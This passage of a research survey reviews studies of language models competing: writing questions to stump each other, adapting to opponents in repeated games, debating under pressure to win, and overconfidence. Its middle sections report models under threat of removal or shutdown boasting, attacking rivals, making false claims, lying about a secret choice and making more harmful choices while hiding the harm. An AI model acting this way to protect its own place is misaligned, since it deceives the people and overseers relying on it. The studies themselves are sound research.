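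The judges had instructions to reject a question when in doubt, so they may have rejected some sound questions that were hard to check. But when Chen and colleagues read rejected submissions, they found many real faults. Some calculations contradicted the submitted answer, and some programming questions depended on an unstated version of the language. In other cases, the model found a flaw while checking its work and corrected its reasoning but left the question unchanged.

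In earlier contests, models struggled to challenge each other. Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSumEval*, tested 13 models on seven games, including a mathematics quiz. The software gave one model a random whole number and asked for a problem with that number as its answer. Before the opponent tried the problem, the model had to prove that it worked by solving it without seeing the number. Opponents gave a wrong answer in fewer than 10% of games.

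*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2025) included a round in which models tried to stump each other for chips. The questioner learned the result of each question and could change its approach. Almost all models had a higher success rate when answering than when asking. This partly follows from the rules, since a questioner succeeded when the other model failed to answer correctly, and the models answered most questions correctly. This difference doesn't show whether the questioners used the results.

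In a more recent test, *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model puts four rounds of mathematics questions to two other models and reads short summaries of their answers. It must then write a final question that exactly one of them can solve, which rules out both trivial and impossible questions. The best of five models managed this in 44.9% of sessions. Success was most common when one answering model was small and the other large. In those cases, a moderately hard question may work even if the questioner has learned little from the earlier rounds.

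Pratt and colleagues also trained a model on this task alone, with no new mathematics data and no reward for correct answers, and it got better at solving competition problems. This suggests that writing questions of the right difficulty draws on much the same knowledge as answering them. If so, Claude Opus 4.6's high rejection rate may depend less on gaps in its knowledge than on how carefully it checks its own questions.

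## Do models adapt to an opponent in repeated games, where the best reply can be computed?

In a repeated game, two players make the same kind of choice round after round, and a table gives the score for each combination of choices. If researchers also program one of the players, they can calculate the best reply, which is the choice with the highest average score against that opponent. They can then work out how much a model should have gained from the record of earlier rounds. The LivingArena tournament can't show this, because nobody can say what the best next question in a match would have been. By this standard, some recent models adapt without help. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 worked out the strategies of programmed rock-paper-scissors opponents faster than people did. But other models lost to very simple programs, and in negotiations and card games much of the improvement came from software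 added around the model.

### Scoring play against the best reply

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The average score per round for each choice is then

rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0

paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25

scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25.

Paper is the best reply. Over 100 rounds, a player who always chooses it should finish about 25 points ahead, while a player who chooses at random should finish about level. The standard deviation of either total is about 8 points, since it is about 0.83 for one round and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The expected lead is about three times that, so learning should be easy to tell from luck. Over ten rounds, the expected lead is 2.5 points and the standard deviation is 2.6, so even perfect play would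 be hard to tell from luck.

A model's score can also be expressed as the share of the possible gain that it achieved:

(model's score − random player's score) / (best reply's score − random player's score).

A model that averages 0.1 points a round against this opponent has closed 40% of the gap.

A high score alone doesn't prove learning, because a model that plays mostly paper from the start would also score the 25 points. Researchers can rule out such a bias by varying habits across opponents, or by checking that the score starts near zero and then climbs.

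### From GPT-4 to models that learn faster than people

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 failed to adapt to a program that alternated between two options. They were playing Battle of the Sexes, a game in which each player prefers a different option but both want to choose the same one. The best reply to the program is to alternate in step with it, and people who play this game together often settle on taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, which matched the program's choice only half the time.

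Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, tested newer models over many more rounds. Each model played rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. The conditions closely matched those of an earlier experiment with 411 people. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and countered them. The models had no added software to track the opponent.

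Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed-rule programs, mainly because the models found the programs' patterns sooner. People who kept playing reached similar win rates. The programs' rules and the models' weights stayed the same throughout, so a rising win rate is strong evidence of in-context adaptation.

However, the models and the people all did little better than chance against the most complex fixed-rule program, and win rates were mostly lower against the programs that adapted. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it couldn't make use of a long record.

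To describe the difference between players, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, which here depended on how well the program predicted a player's next move. For people and GPT OSS 120B, the programs that best balanced accuracy and simplicity tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. Those for the Gemini models also tracked which move followed which. This helps against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because each move appears a third of the time and counts alone can't predict the next one. But a program can predict a model's choices without working the way the model does, and Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses.

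They also contrast their results with an earlier ten-round test in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. Models have clearly improved since then, though the older ones had only ten rounds to learn.

### Losing to a simple rule

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against two bots. The first bot repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one. The second bot repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move its last one beats. On average, the models finished 4.50 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.44 behind the second. People finished 2.01 wins ahead of the first and 6.42 ahead of the second.

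A random player would break even on average, so a failure to learn doesn't fully explain the models' losses to the second bot. The bots' rules may help explain them.

| Last round | First bot's next move | Winning reply | Second bot's next move | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's paper beat bot's rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Player's scissors lost to bot's rock | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock |

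The replies that beat the first bot lose to the second in both situations, so a model with a fixed habit that suits the first bot could win that match and lose the other badly without learning anything in either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 7.00 wins ahead of the first bot and 20.33 behind the second. GPT-4o finished 12.33 ahead of the first and 6.33 behind the second. Claude 3.7 was the only model to finish ahead of both bots, and it led the second by just 0.67.

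Habit may also have helped the people against the second bot, because Zheng and colleagues note that human players tend to repeat a winning move, which is the right reply to that bot. Repeating a winning move only produces a tie against the first bot, but people beat that one too. The figures for individual models are rough because each model probably met each bot only three times. The averages are all multiples of one third.

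### Reading the opponent and acting on it

A model may lose because it mispredicts the opponent's move, or because it predicts correctly but still chooses the wrong reply. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found evidence of the second problem. In their test, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed odds that the model had to infer. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best reply.

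Sobotka and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates how likely the opponent is to choose each action from the model's internal activity just before it chooses its own. In about 95% of games, the best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The models' internal activity evidently contained useful information that they didn't use. But with a fixed opponent, this information is little more than a count of past actions, and a similar formula that used only the visible record came close to matching the probe. The models also did worse partly because they strongly preferred whichever action was labeled "A".

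The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between belief and action largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, in games with two actions, but returned in games with three.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found almost the reverse in GPT-5.4. They used a hide-and-seek game with two places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. The opponent was a program that kept updating its prediction of what the other player would do. In 54 decisions from recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate the opponent's prediction itself, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct prediction. Letting the model keep its own notes did not reliably improve its forecasts.

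The two results are compatible because the opponents differ. When an opponent plays with fixed odds, a model only has to count its past choices, so most of the difficulty lies in using the count. If the opponent is also learning, the count soon goes out of date and prediction becomes the harder part. Xie and colleagues also warn that better play doesn't prove a model understands its opponent. With only two places to choose from, any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the same choice, however inaccurate it is.

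### Settling into an equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a theoretical reason to expect adaptation. A "reasonably reasoning" agent learns its opponents' strategies from the record of play, and its choices eventually come close to the best reply to what it has learned. Kang proves that if every player does this, and none of them rules out the others' true strategies from the start, play will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable choice can be beaten, and it doesn't establish how many rounds are needed.

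Kang then had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five games for at least 200 rounds each, with 20 runs per game. The games were Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and three others about competing price promotions, help that may discourage the recipient from working, and a seller who can pass off poor goods as good ones. The models chose their moves in one of three ways. In the plain version, with reasoning switched off, they named an action. In the second, based on work by Akata and colleagues, they predicted the opponent's next move before choosing. In the third, an added planner had the model pick the opponent's likely strategy from a list and then simulated how different plans would turn out.

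By rounds 190 to 200, play matched some equilibrium in every run, except when the plain version played the selling game. But models can match an equilibrium without adapting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. In Kang's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. Defecting scores higher in any single round, so two models that always defect are in equilibrium from round one, even if they never read the record.

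In a harder test, the prompt included a particular cooperative arrangement for each game and an instruction to expect the other side to follow it. The plain and predict-first versions never followed the arrangement in the final rounds of any game. With the planner, the models followed it at least 99.5% of the time. When the models also had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the planner version's rate fell to between 73% and 79%, still far above the rates of the other two versions.

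Predicting the next move can't sustain cooperation alone, because a player who expects the other to cooperate earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. But in Kang's arrangement, the other player responds to a defection by defecting for three rounds, during which the first defector earns at most 0 a round instead of 3. The planner took these later rounds into account. In this experiment, then, the cooperation came from the added machinery, which had a list of strategies and a strong hint about which one to expect. We can learn little from the plain version about how the same model would play if allowed to reason.

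*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that reasoned while playing a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. The prompt gave neither the name of the game nor the opponent's strategy. In one match, the opponent was a program that always cooperates, so the best reply was to defect. The researchers followed the model's reasoning sentence by sentence in round 14. Once the model had identified the opponent's strategy, the probability that it would defect rose sharply. We would expect this sequence from an unaided model that adapts, though one match can't show how often it happens.

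A model can also respond to every move without adapting in this sense. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies and applied them to ten-round games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. One was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against a program that always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player would keep earning 3 a round under Kang's payoffs and never discover that it could earn 5 by defecting. So recognising a model's strategy doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about its opponent.

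### Memory of earlier games

When two models play each other repeatedly, the software can give them a record of their earlier games. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, compared several kinds of memory over five games of rock-paper-scissors against the same opponent. Each game had six rounds, and the score was rounds won minus rounds lost. The opponents were copies of Qwen2.5-14B instructed to follow particular strategies.

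| What the player received | Average score, Qwen2.5-14B | Average score, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier games | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Notes written by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| Plan written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Notes written by a specially trained model | 3.28 | 3.27 |

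Neither player gained anything from the full record. Notes from a stronger model helped, but by far the best results came from notes written by a copy of Qwen2.5-14B. Cai and colleagues had trained this copy to write notes, rewarding it according to how well the player did in the next game. The player's weights never changed, so it adapted in context, but it relied on another model that had been trained to extract useful lessons.

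The low scores with the human plans are surprising, because their writers knew the opponent's strategy. Knowing how to beat an opponent is apparently not enough if the player can't follow the advice. The trained model may have done better partly because it had learned to write instructions that this kind of player would carry out.

Memory can also change how a model plays without making it play better. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how often models repeated an action when they had the same options in card and board games. Memory of earlier hands made play less repetitive in 9 of 13 testable combinations of model and game. This change shows that the models used the memory, but more varied play is not necessarily better.

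*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated negotiation, which is closer to debate because the players exchange messages. In one game, the seller's costs are 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, so a deal divides 20 points between them. Two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiated 20 times, each time with the full history of their earlier talks. In most pairings, the results of the last five negotiations were much like those of the first five.

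Liu and colleagues conclude that models may fail to adapt even when asked to. But both sides had the history, and in any deal a better price for one is a worse price for the other, so the results might also have stayed the same if both had learned equally well. A fixed opponent would have made a failure to adapt clearer.

Their remedy adapts fictitious play, a classical procedure in which a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Counting doesn't work for negotiation because the same message rarely occurs twice, so a second language model reads the history and imitates the opponent. The negotiating model drafts five possible messages, simulates the rest of the talks after each one, and sends the message with the best simulated result.

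Liu and colleagues tested this method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in both roles of two negotiation games. It produced the largest improvement over the plain model in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although some of its leads were tiny. Turning on the models' "thinking" mode lowered the score in four of the eight comparisons where it was available. Some of the benefit came from comparing several drafts, since having a model judge them without simulating the opponent also helped in most cases. However, the imitation of the opponent got better at identifying the best draft as the history grew, so the system as a whole was learning about its opponent.

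In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a running estimate of its opponent's style in three card and dice games, and changed nothing else. Its average winnings rose from 0.778 to 0.928 per game in Leduc Hold'em, a small form of poker, and from 1.444 to 2.050 in the bidding game Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice they fell slightly, from 0.217 to 0.200.

### From payoff tables to judges

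These experiments make it plausible that a capable model could adapt to an opponent in a debate, since some models can find a pattern in a record of earlier rounds and use it without help. They also suggest that adaptation will vary between models and that giving a model a longer transcript may not help. Debates are usually much shorter than the games in which models visibly learned, and a three-round peer battle leaves little time to discover an opponent's habits.

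In debates, too, a habit can be mistaken for adaptation. A debater that always demands sources will do well against an opponent that never gives them, just as a player that always chooses paper does well against one that favours rock. To test for adaptation, researchers would need to pair the same debater with opponents that have different weaknesses and see whether its attacks change to match. If the software also supplies summaries of past debates or simulates replies, they would need to repeat the test without these aids before crediting the model with adapting.

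The best reply can't be computed in a debate, because a debate has no fixed payoff table and too many possible replies to list. The outcome depends instead on the judge's preferences, so an argument that is the best reply before one judge may lose before another. A model could also improve its results by learning what the judge likes, such as longer answers, without learning anything about its opponent. It could learn this from verdicts only if it saw them during the contest, as LivingArena's questioners do but Auto-Arena's models don't.

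## How does the pressure to win change tone, accuracy and confidence?

Telling a model to win can change how it debates before it has learned anything about its opponent or judge. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told leading models that only one of them could win and that losers would lose their place on the platform. The models boasted and attacked each other more, and fewer of their claims held up when checked. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that debaters start out too confident of winning and grow more confident as the debate goes on. Neither study establishes that models have a drive to win. Both results depend heavily on the prompt, and a later experiment suggests that a concrete rule about elimination matters more than hostile wording.

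### Debating under threat of removal

In each round of these debates, all the models write at the same time, after reading everything from the earlier rounds. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary debates of this kind with a competitive version, in which each model's instructions describe the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner. A model wins only if an evaluator adopts its proposal, and the loser will be "removed from the platform". The instructions add that completing the task is still the first priority.

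The small group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. A larger group added six models and so contained the ten highest-ranked on Chatbot Arena in August 2025. The groups had three tasks: answering difficult factual questions that require a lot of searching, developing a research proposal on an open question, and writing a short persuasive essay on a social issue.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on four behaviours: puffery (grand, unverifiable praise of one's own proposal), incendiary tone (language meant to stir up fear, anger or urgency), aggressiveness (belittling opponents or their ideas) and sycophancy (flattery). The over-competition score is the average of the four, so an answer that scores 4 for puffery and 0 for the rest gets only 1 overall.

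For the factual questions, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer. The other two tasks have no correct answer, so Ma and colleagues had a model pick out the claims in each text, search the web for evidence and rate each claim 0, 0.5 or 1 for factuality. These are the results for the group of four:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, with a fair judge |
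|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Topic shift | 14.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Research proposal | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Topic shift | 25.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% |
| Persuasive essay | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Topic shift | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% |

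Over-competition rose on all three tasks, though it stayed low on the factual questions, which have definite answers. In the research proposals, puffery rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and aggressiveness from 0.06 to 1.59, while the language stayed fairly calm. In the essays, incendiary tone rose most, from 0.24 to 1.62. Sycophancy, the fourth behaviour, fell slightly on every task.

The scoring rule for aggressiveness also covers calling a rival's ideas "incomplete or inferior", which is hard to avoid when a model has to argue that an evaluator should adopt its own. Some of the writing was much harsher, including a published example in which a model dismisses the other proposals on privacy as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric".

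The drop in accuracy from 0.24 to 0.20 may be chance. The results table gives no margins of error, and with 100 independent answers in each condition, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The fall in factuality is much larger, but part of it may come from counting the same boasting twice. In another published example, a model writes that a software package "makes any application 10x faster". The package doesn't exist, so a fact-checker will find no evidence for the claim. The same sentence can therefore raise the puffery score and lower the factuality score.

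Topic shift is meant to show whether a debate drifts away from its subject. Ma and colleagues measured how similar each answer was to the topic and tested whether the similarity changed over the rounds. They report a consistent shift under pressure, but topic shift fell from 25.4% to 17.5% on the research proposals. The large jump to 80.7% on the essays probably reflects models arguing with each other instead of writing about the issue. However, the published formula counts any statistically significant trend, including one towards the topic, so the percentage alone doesn't show the direction.

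Under pressure, the group of ten had lower over-competition scores (0.11, 0.89 and 0.92) than the group of four on all three tasks. This may be due to which models were added rather than the group's size, since four of the six (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Kimi-K2) were among the less over-competitive models, which would lower the average. There are also no results for an ordinary debate among all ten, so the effect of the threat on this group is unknown.

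### What a judge's comments change

In some debates, another model commented on the proposals after each round, and all the debaters read its comments. The threat of removal stayed the same, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the comments and is in-context adaptation to a judge rather than an opponent.

When a fair judge scored each proposal on criteria such as feasibility or clarity and pointed out its drawbacks, over-competition fell on every task and factuality partly recovered. On the research proposals, aggressiveness dropped from 1.59 to 0.18. Ma and colleagues conclude that comments about the task draw the models' attention back to it. But they report no ordinary debate with a fair judge, so the comments might make any debate more sober rather than counteract competition in particular.

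On the factual questions, the fair judge lowered accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10 in the group of four and from 0.23 to 0.10 in the group of ten. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The judge's prompt may also have contributed, because it contains no correct answer to check against and one of its four criteria is how much confidence an answer shows. If a confident wrong answer scored well in an early round, the published scores could have drawn the other models towards it.

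A biased judge was told to favour one named model, praise its proposals and avoid suggesting specific improvements. With this judge, the previously missing flattery appeared, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Aggressiveness and incendiary tone still fell, while o3 and Grok 4 boasted slightly more. Flattery is a sensible strategy with a judge that plays favourites, but the models may also just have been returning its praise.

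In a third arrangement, the debaters voted in each round for the worst proposal, and the model with the most votes left the debate. Averaging the published behaviour scores gives an over-competition score of 0.59 on the research proposals and 0.70 on the essays, about the same as with a fair judge. Some of the improvement may be because Claude Opus 4, the most incendiary model under pressure, was usually voted out first. On the research proposals, it left in the first round every time.

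Ma and colleagues also scored the explanations that models gave for their votes. On the essays, the score for stating a desire to win rose from 0.05 in the first round to 0.80 in the third, and the score for voting against a rival to protect oneself rose from 0.08 to 0.42. These are the study's clearest signs that behaviour changed during a contest. However, the average survival times imply that only two models remained by the third vote. Each could then stay in only if the other went out, so voting against a rival was much the same as protecting oneself.

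### When both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen studied confidence. Ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 60 debates on six policy motions, such as whether professors should engage in public advocacy. In each debate, two models wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then rebuttals and closing speeches. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100.

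One side wins and the other loses, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Suppose A's true chance is p, which makes B's 1 − p, and their estimates are a and b. Their errors then add up to

(a − p) + (b − (1 − p)) = a + b − 1.

If both debaters say they have a 75% chance of winning, they overestimate their chances by an average of 25 percentage points, whatever their true chances are, because those must add up to 100%. The method therefore works without knowing who won, which is useful here because the six judge models agreed unanimously on only 23 of the 60 debates.

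Both models ended with a bet above 75% in 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%). In the other 23, both ended above 50%, so no model finished a debate expecting to lose. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the closing speech, although half of the debaters had to lose. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

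They then had each model debate a copy of itself, with a note that the opponent was equally competent.

| Debate | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing | Both above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told the odds are exactly even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

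Information about the odds affects the opening bets, which can't be a reaction to anything the opponent wrote. The models lowered these bets when they learned that the opponent was a copy of themselves, and lowered them again when the prompt stated that their chance of winning was 50%.

The rise after that statement varied a great deal between models, and not all of it seems to be overconfidence. About half came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which opened at 36% and 43%, so part of their increase was a return towards the stated odds. In contrast, o3-mini showed no rise, betting exactly 50% after every opening and every closing speech.

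It is less clear why confidence rises. By the closing speech, a model has read its opponent's arguments, but it has also written two more speeches. The templates for those speeches require a passage on why its side wins, and the model bets directly afterwards. A matched control without the opponent's speeches would separate the effects of reading and writing, but the study has none. When Prasad and Nguyen instructed models debating copies of themselves to also consider why the opponent could win, the average bet rose by only 3.1 points instead of 11.1. This suggests that much of the rise comes from one-sided writing.

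The bets may also overstate what the models expect. Under the rules in an appendix, a winner receives its own bet plus the opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If receiving its own bet means a profit of that amount, and not just the return of its stake, a debater with a better than 50% chance of winning should bet everything. At 55%, it gains an average of 0.1 tokens for each token it stakes. One model debating its copy reasoned that it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". But this was probably uncommon in the main debates. Another model compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning and found that 94.4% matched and only 3.1% were too high.

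One follow-up is hard to reconcile with the main result. Five of the models debated with an extra rebuttal round, and their bets averaged 49.7% after the opening and 58.6% after the closing. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the choice of models, but the same five had opened at about 73% in the main debates, so something else about the set-up must have differed.

Confidence can also persist or grow when models aren't trying to win. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes debates about whether sources support a claim. The models' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and both became much more confident in whichever answer they agreed on. They had instructions to be confident, so the size of the rise means little,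 but it came from reaching agreement rather than from beating an opponent.

### A disposition to compete, or obedience?

These results may show that models have a disposition to compete that pressure brings out, or that they play the part described in a prompt about a fight. The same doubt applies to Auto-Arena, since its rules include an instruction to attack. The Hunger Game Debate gives some support to each reading. Without the threat of removal, the models showed almost none of the four behaviours, which makes a strong spontaneous urge to compete unlikely. But the prompt puts the task first and contains no instruction to boast or insult, so the models introduced that behaviour themselves.

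The models also differed in tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most, Claude Opus 4 became the most incendiary, and ChatGPT-4o was the least competitive of the ten. Since all of them received the same instructions, their training must affect how they respond to pressure. This is a kind of disposition, though it appears only when a prompt triggers it.

Such differences may not reflect settled traits. After the debates, Ma and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask each model to reflect once as the winner and once as a loser. As losers in the group of four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 always accepted their punishment. In the group of ten, the same three models responded in over 90% of cases by naming another model that deserved it more. If the published tables are right, their answers about losing reversed when the group grew.

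Every debater in the confidence study had a side to defend, so the study can't show whether their high bets reflect a general habit of overconfidence, the effect of arguing for one side, or something specific to competition. Researchers could test for general overconfidence by showing a finished transcript to another copy of the model as a neutral observer. If its estimates of each side's chance of winning added up to about 100%, the debaters' excess confidence would come from taking part in the debate.

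In experiments with other games, newer models' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models produced strategies for a game after being told to adopt an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with each other, and its aggressive ones never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time, so models differ in how closely they follow the instruction.

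Smaller changes to the prompt matter too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and stated that the game was not zero-sum, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues told their models. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs to realistic dilemmas made 14 models more self-interested on average, and the share of choices that served the common good fell by 10.6 percentage points.

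*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) similarly found, in twelve experiments with six families of models, that most models, including reliably honest ones, moved towards deal-making when they could earn a salary or towards deception when they were anonymous. But pressure doesn't always make models less cooperative. *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts the Hunger Game Debate with an earlier simulated society in which survival incentives and scarce resources led to more cooperation.

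Nobody appears to have repeated either main study with 2026 models, but two recent experiments separate conditions that Ma and colleagues combined in one prompt. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) compared losing with being shut down. A model secretly chose an object from a short list and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. If the model answered no in every copy, it had denied the object it chose.

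When the instructions only defined what counted as losing, models denied their choice in the guessing game in at most 1.3% of games. When the penalty for losing was shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 26.7% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42.0%, but GPT-4o never did. The threat of removal may therefore affect at least some models more than the contest itself does. However, denying a choice in a guessing game differs from boasting in a debate, and these models are no newer than those in the Hunger Game Debate.

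*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested newer models and measured the effect of a threat separately from the effect of its wording. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B chose internet memes to post, some of them harmful, and earned points from a simulated audience. Neither threatening language alone nor an instruction to pursue points aggressively increased harmful choices. A calmly worded rule that a model would be eliminated for missing a points target raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. With that rule in place, aggressive wording added only 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

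The effect of the rule is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 17.3 points. But this pattern is hard to explain if models only imitate the tone of a hostile prompt. They could still be obeying instructions in a broader sense, because a target with a penalty attached indicates what to prioritize.

In another test by Sakib and colleagues, the models faced the same events and pressure but advised a client instead of investing for themselves. The rate of harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash, and fell for none of the three models. It should have fallen if the harmful choices had been driven by concern for their own survival, which Ma and colleagues call a "survival instinct". As advisers, the models also mentioned a risk or harm in a larger share of their harmful choices. Having their own place at stake therefore seems to have made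 them less open about the harm, but no more likely to choose it.

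## When a model takes up what another says, is it learning, copying or thinking again?

Models that read one another's answers tend to end up agreeing, but not necessarily because they persuade each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found that most of this agreement also appeared when the models reconsidered the question without seeing anything from each other. Other models' answers and arguments do have effects of their own, and models also pick up each other's grammar and vocabulary. But these experiments track changes within one conversation or to one answer, so they can't show whether a model has learned anything it could use on a new question. In nearly all of them, researchers also asked the models to cooperate.

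### Matching another speaker's style

Blevins and colleagues tested 16 open models on three collections of human dialogues: everyday conversations for learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn on, the model's replies replaced everything one speaker said.

That made 48 comparisons with the original speakers for each measure. The models matched the length of the previous line significantly more closely than people did in 30 comparisons, reused more of its words in 38, and exceeded people on proper nouns in 17. Blevins and colleagues suspect this comes from training on whole documents, many by a single author, where the best guess is usually that the style will stay the same. Models that had not been further trained to follow instructions matched more closely on most measures, which fits this explanation.

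Some of the apparent matching comes from how rarely a model uses certain words overall. The largest Llama model without instruction training used words such as "some" and "many" less often than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one. Most lines contain none, so a model that rarely uses these words will usually match the previous line even if that line has no effect on its output.

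Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, found a similar problem with grammar. Eberstadt counted how many grammar rules from the previous line reappeared in each of the models' replies to the everyday dialogues. (One such rule builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase.) All eight instruction-trained models reused more of these rules than people did. But their replies contained more rules altogether, and a reply with more rules will share more of them with any line, even one from an unrelated conversation. After adjusting for this, Eberstadt could no longer distinguish three of the eight models from people, and the gap between four others and people shrank.

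The follow-up study used real conversations. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed records of people talking to ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This time the measure had a direction, so that it could separate the model's matching of the user from the user's matching of the model:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

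If a model uses a negative word such as "not" in 50% of its replies, but in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one, its score is 0.21. The average scores for the English conversations were as follows.

| Who is replying | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
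| People to each other, technical support | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT matched its users about twice as much as they matched it on function words (small words such as "the", "and" and "not"), and three times as much on nouns. In the other seven languages, it also matched users more than they matched it. The figure for nouns needs some caution, because an answer to a question about a recipe will probably mention the recipe. A long answer also has more room to repeat the user's nouns, and the ChatGPT conversations contain about ten times as much text per turn as the technical-support ones.

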